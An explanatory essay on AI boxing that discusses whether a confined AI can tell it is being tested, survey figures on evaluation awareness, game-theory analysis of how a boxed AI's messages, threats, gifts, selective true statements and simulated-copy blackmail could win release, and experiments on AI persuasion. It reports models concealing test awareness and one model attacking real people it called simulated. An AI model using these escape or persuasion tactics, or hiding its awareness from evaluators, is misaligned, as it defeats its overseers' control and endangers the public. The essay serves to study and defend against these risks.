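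This reply may be right about evidence, but the box is still unsafe because an AI can act on a suspicion it cannot confirm. Suppose it puts the chance that someone is watching at one in a thousand, and the chance that a watcher would release it in response to a message at one in ten. If the message takes an hour to write, it is worth writing as long as the AI values release more than 10,000 hours of work, which is a little over a year of continuous work. To prevent such messages, the captors would have to make the AI's suspicion negligible or make messages much harder or riskier to send.

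One commenter proposed Conway's Game of Life, a much simpler world than Factorio. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and a computer updates every cell at each step by a fixed rule based on the cell's neighbours. An AI built out of these cells would see no sign of the computer slowing down, because everything in its world would slow down together. The captors could therefore limit the computer's speed, which would give them plenty of time to shut the AI off if it began improving itself. This persuaded one of tailcalled's critics that the idea was more workable than it had seemed.

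The main advantage of such a world is that, as Chalmers advised, it contains no information about people, so even an AI that had worked out it was in a box would not know how to persuade anyone. But that makes it hard to get anything useful out of the AI. A critic pointed out that its concepts would be so different from ours that no one could predict from its behaviour how an AI would act in the real world, and that a grid large enough to contain anything interesting would need an impossible amount of computing. An AI meant to solve real problems has to learn about the real world, including human behaviour. tailcalled conceded that the plan would fail if developers built too much of that knowledge into the AI beforehand.

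### How often current models suspect a test

Language models already have much of that knowledge, including accounts of how people test AI, so they start with the idea that they might be in a test. An AI raised in Factorio would have to come up with that idea itself. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test has guessed that somebody arranged its surroundings and is watching the result, which is close to, but not the same as, inferring that it is in a box.

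*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers. If a model believes its chain of thought is being read, anything it writes there could in principle be a message to its captors.

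A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and other studies have found much lower rates. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave eight models simulated cybersecurity tasks and searched their reasoning for several kinds of suspicion. *SayDo* (2026) looked for suspicion in models controlling simulated robots, both when they replied once and when they kept responding to what the robot's camera showed.

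| Source | Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, as reported by 凤凰网 | Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release test | Considers whether it is under evaluation | 96% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Claude Mythos 5, cybersecurity tasks | Considers, unprompted, that the task tests its alignment | 2% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Claude Mythos 5, cybersecurity tasks | Identifies an alignment test when asked afterwards | 45% |
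| Järviniemi and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity tasks | States that the results of its actions are fabricated | 89% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity tasks | States that the results of its actions are fabricated | 24% |
| *SayDo* | Several models, single replies about hazardous robot tasks | Suspects an evaluation | 19% |
| *SayDo* | Several models, continuous control in hazardous robot tasks | Suspects an evaluation | 6% |

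The rows differ partly because of what the researchers counted and partly because of the test setting. An "alignment test" checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and a model could easily recognise a cybersecurity exercise without guessing that it was an alignment test. *SayDo* counted only runs with visible reasoning, and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accounted for most of the suspicion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models very rarely voiced suspicion in its test environments. The 96% figure is therefore good evidence about a recent model in one test, but not a general rate for AI systems.

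Models can recognise tests more often than they mention them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and tasks into tests and real use. The score was how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. They would probably recognise fewer tests if nobody asked them to look.

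### Can captors build a convincing world?

In early experiments for *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), AI agents in a simulated habitat inferred from its faults that they were in a simulation. The sensor clock counted from zero, readings taken at different times could share a timestamp, and crew members sometimes vanished briefly from their compartments. After the researchers corrected these faults, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three of 672 runs, and no agent in those three claimed to be in one. The researchers acknowledged that this did not guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real.

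*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) similarly found that GPT-5.2 was far less suspicious in simulations of ordinary use than in traditional tests. On three measures, its rate of suspicion in the simulations was within 2.6 times the rate in real use. These results support tailcalled's view that a lawful and consistent world gives an AI few clues. However, the models studied were not obviously searching for a way out, so the results may overstate how well the same worlds would fool a system that was.

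Models can also misread good evidence. In cybersecurity simulations run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 once concluded from a website's security certificate that the site had to be real, because no simulation could have the necessary key. Elsewhere it decided that the certificate and everything else on the site was fake. Mistaking something real for a simulation could be dangerous. During a real evaluation in July 2026, the same model attempted an attack on people unconnected to the test while calling them simulated. Anthropic's models had already made such errors in evaluations whose instructions described a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a faulty set-up had connected those evaluations to the internet.

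### Can the captor tell, and do the results carry over?

One commenter on *Boxing an AI?* warned that the captors might not be able to tell whether the AI had worked out where it was. Another concluded that hiding the box recreates the ordinary AI-box problem and makes it harder for the gatekeeper, who no longer knows whether the AI is trying to persuade them.

Recent findings support this worry. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. A captor who relied on the newer model to mention its suspicions would have missed most of them.

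Captors may be able to look inside the model instead. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. Anthropic has since used internal readouts to look for cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complained that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

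That effect decides whether a hidden box is useful. If an AI behaves in the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the captors can learn from it even after it has seen through their world. The evidence on this is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.
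- In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not always change the outcome. In one run, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

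A model's answers about whether its situation is real may not predict how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July incident in simulation and added to Mythos 5's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the test. The model increasingly agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions.

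Even if an AI never suspected it was in a box, its behavior might show its captors little about how it would treat people. The commenter who raised the problem of detection also pointed out that the values people most want an AI to have concern people. An AI cannot show that it would serve humanity in a universe without humans, and filling the game with accurate simulated ones would be extremely difficult and possibly cruel. tailcalled suggested testing how the AI treats simple characters, animals or other AIs, and regarded the hidden box as one test among several. That more modest use seems reasonable, because captors would learn something important if a system cheated other AIs in Factorio, though they would still need to test a well-behaved one among people.

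Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use resemble a safety test. A system that hides its aims until it is sure nobody is testing it would then never be sure. The plan would need only to create enough doubt, not to imitate the world flawlessly. But it assumes that doubt makes a system more careful, and Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to keep attacking them.

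## Why might a careful captor still be moved by a message?

A captor who cannot rely on a system's behaviour in tests must still decide how to treat its messages. Some gatekeepers in the role-play games gave in out of curiosity or compassion. A captor with neither weakness could still have good reason to change their mind, because a message can carry evidence. Economists analyse such cases as signalling games, in which a sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message before the receiver decides what to do. Treating the AI as the sender shows how far its messages should move a captor who reasons perfectly.

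### A release decision in numbers

Suppose the system is either safe or unsafe, and that it knows which but the captor does not. The captor starts by giving it a 0.2 probability of being safe. Releasing a safe system gains 1, releasing an unsafe one loses 9, and keeping the system confined gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the system is safe, release is worth on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

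Release is therefore worthwhile only if p is at least 0.9. When p is 0.2, release has an expected value of −7, so the captor keeps the system confined. To justify release, a message would have to raise the odds that the system is safe from 1:4 to 9:1, so a safe system would have to be 36 times as likely as an unsafe one to send it.

How sure a captor must be that a release is safe depends on how bad an unsafe release would be compared with how good a safe one would be, and captors can argue about that ratio. For illustration, if an unsafe release were 99 times as bad as a safe one is good, the captor would need to be 99% sure that the release was safe.

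### Claims that cost nothing

Suppose the system writes that it is safe. This is cheap talk, a message that the system can send without penalty and the captor cannot check. A safe system and an unsafe one that wanted to get out would be equally likely to send it, so the captor's probability stays at 0.2.

Better wording does not help. If captors began to release systems that used certain wording, unsafe systems would use it too, and it would no longer distinguish them from safe ones. Over all the messages the system might send, a captor who updates correctly must end up with probabilities of safety that average 0.2. At least one message must therefore leave the probability below 0.9, which is too low for release. A system that wants to get out would never send that message if another one worked better, so none can work better. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) lists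 the case where the sender always wants the same one of two actions as a standard example of talk that conveys nothing.

Computer security offers a parallel in which the deceiver is the defender. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, analysed a network that contains real machines and honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers. The defender can describe any machine as either kind, and wants the attacker to choose decoys. When both sides follow fixed strategies, the defender describes every machine the same way. The attacker ignores the description and decides from the known proportion of decoys.

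People do not always behave like these ideal players. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts, while receivers sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. A real captor may therefore believe a claim they should ignore, or dismiss a useful one.

### When interests partly agree

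Captors ask about many things besides release, and on some of them even an unsafe system may want much the same as they do. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can convey in such cases when the receiver can't check the message. In their model, the sender knows a number and the receiver chooses an action after hearing the message. The sender wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose if they knew the number too, so the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains it. The further apart their interests are, the fewer intervals there can be, until only one is left and the message conveys nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

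Suppose a job needs between 0 and 100 days of computing time, with every length equally likely. The captor wants to grant the time needed, and the system wants ten days more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the allowance granted and the one it wants. If the captor took exact figures at face value, the system would add ten days to each, so the captor cannot trust them. However, the system can still credibly say whether the job needs more or less than 30 days. The captor responds to "less" with 15 days and to "more" with 65, the averages of the two ranges. If the job needs exactly 30 days, the system would like 40, which is 25 days from both allowances, so it gains nothing by misreporting. It prefers the lower allowance for a shorter job and the higher one for a longer job. But if it wanted at least 25 extra days, the captor could not trust even this rough report.

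A comparison can also be credible when the speaker and listener have conflicting interests. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller with two goods wants a buyer to take either one and does not care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a system that wanted its captors to build one of two reactor designs, and did not care which, could compare them honestly. Its assurance that the better design is safe to build would still be cheap talk, and the comparison would lose its value if the system secretly preferred one design.

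Release is a bad topic to discuss with a confined AI because safe and unsafe systems would both argue for it. A captor may get useful estimates from a system on other subjects and still learn nothing from its claim to be safe.

### Evidence that the sender chooses

The system does better if it can offer the result of a test it designed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full outcome. If the investigation were perfect, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that always implicates the guilty and also implicates three in seven of the innocent. An implicated defendant is then as likely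 to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts everyone implicated, which is 60% of defendants. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly.

A system that wanted release could, in the same way, choose a test that every safe system passes, along with one in 36 unsafe ones. If 180 of 900 systems are safe and 720 are unsafe, then 180 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes has a 0.9 probability of being safe, so the captor releases it. In total, the captor releases 200 of the 900 systems, or about 22%.

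| What the captor sees | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Release rate | Captor's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncheckable claims | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A perfect test | 180 | 0 | 20% | 180 |
| The test that best serves a sender who wants release | 180 | 20 | 22% | 0 |

The captor gains nothing from the sender's test, because 20 losses of 9 cancel 180 gains of 1. This is by design, since a sender who wants release lets more unsafe systems pass until the captor is only just willing to act. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, found something similar for a list of yes-or-no questions, where the AI knows the answers and wants the person to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, a person facing the AI's best strategy guesses no better than without it. If the answers are related, the person may benefit,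 but can never get more than 1.5 times as many right. The best case they constructed, with six questions, gave a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26.

The 22% is also the maximum, because Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that no other form of communication gets a sender a better result with a receiver who updates correctly. If more than 22% of cases ended with a probability of at least 0.9, the average would be above 0.2. Captors who release a much larger share must therefore have started from the wrong probability, misjudged the evidence, or changed their minds about what was at stake.

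A high threshold for release limits how much the sender gains from choosing the test. Here, the sender's test raises the release rate only about two percentage points above that of a perfect test. If the captor needed to be only 50% sure, the release rate could reach 40%.

### What could commit a confined AI?

The 22% depends on commitment, which means the sender must fix the test in advance and be unable to falsify or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow gave five kinds of setting in which this is roughly true. The law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the accused. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and apply it to everyone. Organisations follow fixed rules about what information they gather for performance reviews. Medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol patients. A software company can let customers try the product.

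No court or profession can hold a confined AI to a promise, but its captors could make a commitment binding without meaning to. Suppose they ask the system to help design its own safety tests, then run the tests and read every result themselves. The system can't fake an outcome, but it has chosen what to test. This is close to the software trial, and the captors may feel especially confident because they saw the results themselves.

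The commitment would have to be almost perfect. In slides on a communication experiment, Frechette (2017) described a sender who announces a rule for reporting the colour of a ball. After seeing the ball, the sender may secretly revise the message, and the announced rule applies only with a certain probability. The same idea can be applied to the release decision. An unsafe system that can revise its result will always report a pass, and the captor can tolerate a pass from at most one unsafe system in 36. If the chance of secret revision is above about 2.8%, a pass never justifies release, even if the announced test was perfect.

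Reputation may partly replace commitment. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Joel Sobel that a sender in repeated dealings may communicate more honestly to build credibility. A confined system could therefore give its captor a long run of good answers. But the incentive lasts only while the system values future trust more than a successful lie, and a system that escapes may no longer need its captor's trust.

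Training is another candidate. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human ratings turns a model's words into something like Kamenica and Gentzkow's signal, because it selects text that makes users believe the model has complied. Training fixes how a model tends to respond before a conversation begins. But the judge in the example knows exactly how often the investigation implicates innocent people, whereas a captor does not know what an unsafe version of the model would have written. The comparison therefore does more to explain why a model's assurances may be convincing than why a perfect reasoner should accept them.

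The result is also difficult to apply to a system that already knows whether it is safe, because the prosecutor chooses the investigation without knowing who is guilty. A safe AI would lose nothing by offering a perfect test, so captors should be suspicious of an AI that offers an imperfect test when a better one is available. The 22% result fits better if the person choosing the test wants a particular answer but does not know the true one, as might be the case for a developer eager to launch a product.

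Captors do better when they choose the test themselves. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and, if satisfied, deploys another. If the AI cannot tell which situation it is in, it must behave the same way in both. If it misbehaves with probability q in each, the chance that it passes the test and then misbehaves in use is (1 − q) × q, which is at most a quarter. This limit no longer holds if the AI can recognise the test.

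### Promises and threats

A message can matter in this model by changing the probability that the system is safe, or by changing what the captor stands to gain and lose. A promise seems to do the second. If the system promises enough cures and inventions to raise the gain of a safe release from 1 to 36, release breaks even when the probability of safety is 0.2, because the expected gain (0.2 × 36) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 9).

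Releasing the system in return for promised benefits assumes that it will keep its promise once it is out, when the captor may be unable to enforce it. A safe system might keep it, but an unsafe one could make the same promise or a larger one. The captor should also have counted the likely benefits of a safe system before reading any message, in which case the promise gives no new reason for release. And a system capable of far more good than the captor had assumed is probably capable of far more harm. If the gain and the loss both grow 36-fold, the threshold for release is still 0.9. The best reply is to ask for the promised goods before releasing the system. If a cure can be checked and delivered through the channel, the captor can get it without releasing the system.

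Threats work by making refusal worse for the captor. At a probability of 0.2, release is worth −7, so the harm from refusing would have to exceed 7 before release became the better choice. The system must therefore threaten something nearly as bad as the release of an unsafe AI. The captor must also believe that the system can do this from inside the box and would carry out the threat after a refusal, even though doing so might gain it nothing.

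Even a credible threat counts against release, as gatekeepers in the one-sentence games pointed out. If the threat lowers the probability of safety from 0.2 to 0.05, release is worth −8.5, and the threatened harm has to be even greater to justify giving in. Captors can also remove the incentive for threats by deciding in advance never to give in to them, provided the system knows this and believes it. They should still investigate, since a system that really can cause harm from inside has revealed a flaw in its confinement.

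### Gifts and small favours

A gift is harder to dismiss because the benefit is real. In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) considered an AI that arrives in a message from extraterrestrials and runs on an isolated computer on the Moon. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity. Accepting seems rational, but they pointed out that it starts a trade with no clear limit. Twenty-five such increases, each small on its own, would multiply the system's capacity more than tenfold.

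Unsafe systems, like safe ones, have reason to be generous, as in the one-sentence games, so a gift is weak evidence of safety. The appeal assumes that it is stronger evidence, or that a captor who accepts a gift owes something for it. The captor should keep a cure that works, but leave their estimate of the probability of safety roughly unchanged and judge each request as if no gift had come before it.

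An AI's advice can itself be harmful even when it agrees with known facts. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, give the example of a treatment that helps 40% of patients. An AI studies a new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger one does, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the doctors knew. They treat the whole of the larger group and help no one. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the advice can affect, so that the doctors know the most harm it could do.

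An individual guard may also have private reasons to accept. Hippke and Learned imagined a night-time conversation with a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. The guard might reason perfectly and still release the system, because saving her could matter more to them than a risk that falls mostly on other people. The numbers in the release decision represent everyone's gains and losses, but the guard may weigh them differently.

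### Claimed proofs of good intent

A proof differs from an assurance if the captor can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk, in which senders can lie freely, from verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. A genuine proof is a form of verifiable disclosure. It could justify release even if the prior probability that the system is safe were 0.2, as long as every safe system could supply a proof and at most one in 36 unsafe systems could get a false or irrelevant one accepted.

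The one-sentence games on LessWrong showed how hard it is for a gatekeeper to judge such a proof unaided. A computer can check each step reliably, but it checks only the statement that the system set out to prove. For example, the system might prove that its program sends data only to a certain list of addresses, but the captor still wouldn't know what it would write to the people at those addresses. The appeal therefore depends on the proven statement matching what the captor means by "safe", and on the program in the proof being the one that will run after release. Captors should write the statement themselves and use their own checker. If nobody can state the desired property precisely, the system can't prove it, even if it is sincere.

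### A moral claim to freedom

The system might argue that confinement wrongs it. The AI player in pinkgothic's published game won by appealing to compassion, and Hippke and Learned asked whether it would be ethical to imprison a mind that expressed terrible pain. They also thought news of such a prisoner could leak and a public movement might form to free it.

A plea based on suffering does not depend on the system being safe, since an unsafe mind could suffer too. Like a threat, it increases the harm counted against refusal, and at a probability of 0.2 that harm would again have to be more than 7. But a plea is not a sign of danger as a threat is. It assumes that the system is the kind of thing people can wrong, that this confinement wrongs it, and that release is the remedy.

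The system's own testimony is weak evidence that it is suffering. A system that wanted to get out could describe suffering whether or not it was suffering, and a model trained on human writing has many descriptions to draw on. This does not show that the claim is false, so captors who thought before the message that the system might be able to suffer should still think so afterwards.

The best reply accepts that the claim may be true but disputes the remedy. People sometimes quarantine infectious patients who have done nothing wrong, and they owe those patients good conditions and a stay no longer than necessary. Captors could likewise fix whatever the system says is painful, pause the system, or limit how long they confine it. None of these exposes anyone else to an unsafe system. The system's argument is strongest against captors who have no plan for settling whether it is safe, because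 they would then never release it.

### Is the captor a simulated copy?

One strange appeal comes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. The AI tells the captor that it has created several million conscious copies of them, each placed in the exact situation the captor was in five minutes ago, and that it will torture every copy that refuses to release it. The copies have the same memories and are reading the same message, so the captor cannot tell whether they are the original. The AI argues that because the copies greatly outnumber the original, the captor is probably a copy and will be tortured for refusing.

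Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* had defended the crucial step in a similar story. Dr. Evil, safe in a base on the Moon, learns that philosophers have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original. More generally, he argued that people should divide their confidence about who they are equally among everyone in their world whose experiences are indistinguishable from their own.

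To support this, Elga imagined that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. On heads they wake only Al, and on tails only the duplicate. According to Elga, whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. Suppose instead that both wake however the coin lands, and that one of them then learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. He is in the same position as before, so he should again give heads 10%. But if he had been more confident of being Al than of being the duplicate, this news would have raised his estimate for heads above 10%. He must therefore have thought he was equally likely to be either. Elga argued that Al can't infer heads from his memories of being Al, because the duplicate has the same memories.

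In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejected Elga's principle, objecting that such rules treat uncertainty as though it were a known risk and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. The dispute matters less to a captor than it may seem, because the principle applies only among people who exist in the same world. It does not require a person to take seriously every story in which they are deceived. Dr. Evil knows that the philosophers never send false messages, but the captor has only the word of the system trying to get out. If the captor gives the system's claim a one in a thousand chance of being true, the principle puts the captor's chance of being a copy at slightly less than one in a thousand, whether the system claims a million copies or a billion.

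The threat is also doubtful on physical grounds. A text channel gives the system very little information from which to rebuild a person's memories. In one version, each copy suffers for a thousand years. If the captor can shut the system down within a minute, the system would have to run every copy more than 500 million times faster than real time to finish.

The hardest case is a system that somehow shows that it can do all this. A captor who cared about the copies might then think the loss from refusing is far greater than 7, so the calculation would no longer support refusal. But the original and the copies reason alike, so the captor is in effect choosing a policy for all of them. If that policy is to refuse and shut the system down, a system able to simulate its captor accurately would foresee this, and the threat could not win its release. The system might have bound itself to carry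 out the threat regardless. Even so, agreeing would give much more computing power to a system willing to torture millions of people, and the original captor has no reason to trust it with the copies it has already made.

### True statements, carefully chosen

Each appeal may be partly true, and a conscientious captor might combine the evidence from all of them. Suppose the system presents six true and independent facts about itself, each twice as likely if it is safe as if it is unsafe. Together they multiply the odds that it is safe by 64. This raises the probability of safety from 0.2 to about 0.94, and the captor releases the system.

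The mistake is to treat the six favourable facts as though they had turned up by chance, when the system chose which facts to report. It may have left out six equally weighty facts on the other side, which would bring the probability that it is safe back to 0.2. Or suppose it could search a hundred facts about its history and would find at least six favourable ones whether or not it was safe. Then its reporting six is no evidence of safety. The proportion of favourable facts among the hundred might be evidence, but the system has not reported that.

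*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) uses the word "paltering" for misleading people with true statements, and lists it with undue emotional appeals among the signs of persuasion that a monitor should look for. Checking each statement for accuracy will not catch it. Researchers who know the right answer in an evaluation can instead count any attempt to steer people away from that answer, but a captor deciding whether to release the AI does not know the right answer.

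A confined AI can select which arguments to present, as well as which facts. A captor who has spent three hours discussing the benefits of release has probably not spent as long thinking of dangers the system left out. The longer the conversation, the more reasons for release they will know, even if the overall balance of reasons has not changed. Asking the system for the case against its own release helps only a little, because it can choose weak objections too. Captors can reduce the problem by writing down, before they read anything, what would count for and against release, and how much.

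### When a well-meaning system does harm

The dangers discussed so far come from systems that might be unsafe. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, proved that an informed AI with good intentions can also leave the person it advises worse off. Their examples, whose arithmetic is correct, involve a defender, an attacker and an AI that shares the defender's goals.

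In one example, a defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess. A wrong guess loses the defender 10 points. Without the AI, the defender declines, and the attacker's best response leaves the defender with 3 points. If the AI privately tells the defender which state is true, guessing becomes better whatever the attacker does. The attacker foresees this and switches to a move that leaves the defender with 2 points.

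The other example has a larger loss. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker cannot tell which, it launches a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. Suppose an AI can publicly prove that the defender is strong. When it does, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5.

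These results apply to certain games and do not show that honest advice is harmful in general. Both require an attacker who knows about the AI and adapts to it. A captor who faces no such attacker and reasons correctly cannot expect to do worse by receiving accurate information, since they could always ignore it. The results would matter to a laboratory whose AI published proof of strong security whenever security was strong, because thieves could infer from a day without proof that security was weak.

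The harm also depends on the AI being unable to commit to silence. Once it knows that the defender is strong, it helps by saying so, even though its habit of saying so exposes the defender on other occasions. If its makers could bind it in advance to say nothing about the defender's strength, the defender would get 3 in the first game and 2 in the second, the same as without the AI.

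## How persuasive are current AI systems when they have only text?

A captor who reasoned perfectly would discount most of what a confined AI wrote in its own favour, but real readers are less consistent. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI text changes people's opinions, though none of the experiments below involved a confined AI. In a typical experiment, a paid participant rates their agreement with a claim, exchanges messages with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the claim again. Many experiments compare the change in ratings with that of a control group.

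### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with people who persuade others as a job or as a sport. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or an AI.

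The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral topic did. Every group of human persuaders did worse than the models, although most had time to prepare and a chance of winning £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
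| 19 professional canvassers | Topics seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

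The fourth experiment measured an action, donating real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21p over the control group, about three times the canvassers' 7p. However, donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than releasing a dangerous machine.

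To see how long the effects lasted, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared. The remaining AI effect suggests that some of the change was genuine, because paid volunteers' wish to please researchers would probably not last that long. The fading may limit the harm if a captor can reverse the decision, but it comes too late if the captor has already released the system.

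### Slower and shorter messages

The result most relevant to a confined AI came when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and write about as little. Normally it replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

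These limits removed just under a third of the AI's effect. The constrained AI still moved people by nearly ten points, as much as the best-prepared humans in the experiment, who were coached champion debaters. A captor who imposed the same limits would be corresponding with an AI as persuasive as those debaters, and in the role-play games, people without such training sometimes persuaded their captors to release them. The experiment imposed both limits at once, so it is unclear whether length or delay mattered more.

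Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Under the limits, participants gave it much lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation is consistent with the results for the constrained AI, though persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways.

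Making many claims could persuade readers in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader, or readers might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, but a captor would want to know which is right. If the AI's advantage comes from trying many arguments until one works, limiting it to a few would make its success depend much more on guessing correctly what would move its reader.

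The limits applied to each message, and conversations lasted at most ten turns. At 12 claims per conversation, a system would need about three conversations to make as many claims as it could make in one without the limits. Nobody has tested whether the three together would be as persuasive. Short messages might therefore give less protection than the experiment suggests to a captor who talks to the same system every day for a month.

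*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, also found that information mattered. It covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Personalising the messages and using larger models made less difference. Felix Simon reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that the most successful instruction was to pack messages with facts, and that conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single fixed message.

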